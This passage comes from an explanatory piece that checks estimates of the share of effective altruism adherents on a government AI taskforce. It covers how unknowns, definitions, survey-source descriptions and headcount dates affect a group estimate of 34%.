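| Unknowns | How many people nobody could classify, and how the figure treats them | No number |
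| Range | A low and a high figure, with the reason for each | No number |

The claim that the group contains "adherents" may well be true, but two would be enough to make it true, so it cannot support an estimate of their share. The article also defines effective altruism oddly, as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Few people join a government taskforce for that reason, so a strict reader would count almost nobody.

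The source of names needs the most care, because even a published description can be wrong. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* described one survey's respondents as people the charity running it had worked with before. An organiser replied that most respondents were new to the charity, so anyone relying on the description would have corrected for the wrong bias.

The headcount's date is the easiest thing to check and to forget. A headcount one year out of date would make a true share of 34% appear as 41 to 44%.

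The group estimate of 34% does only moderately well on the same checks. It states a definition, a denominator and a range, but it applies survey evidence from 2019 to 2024 to a headcount from September 2025. It handles unknowns worst, because most of the shares behind it are assumptions about people nobody has asked.
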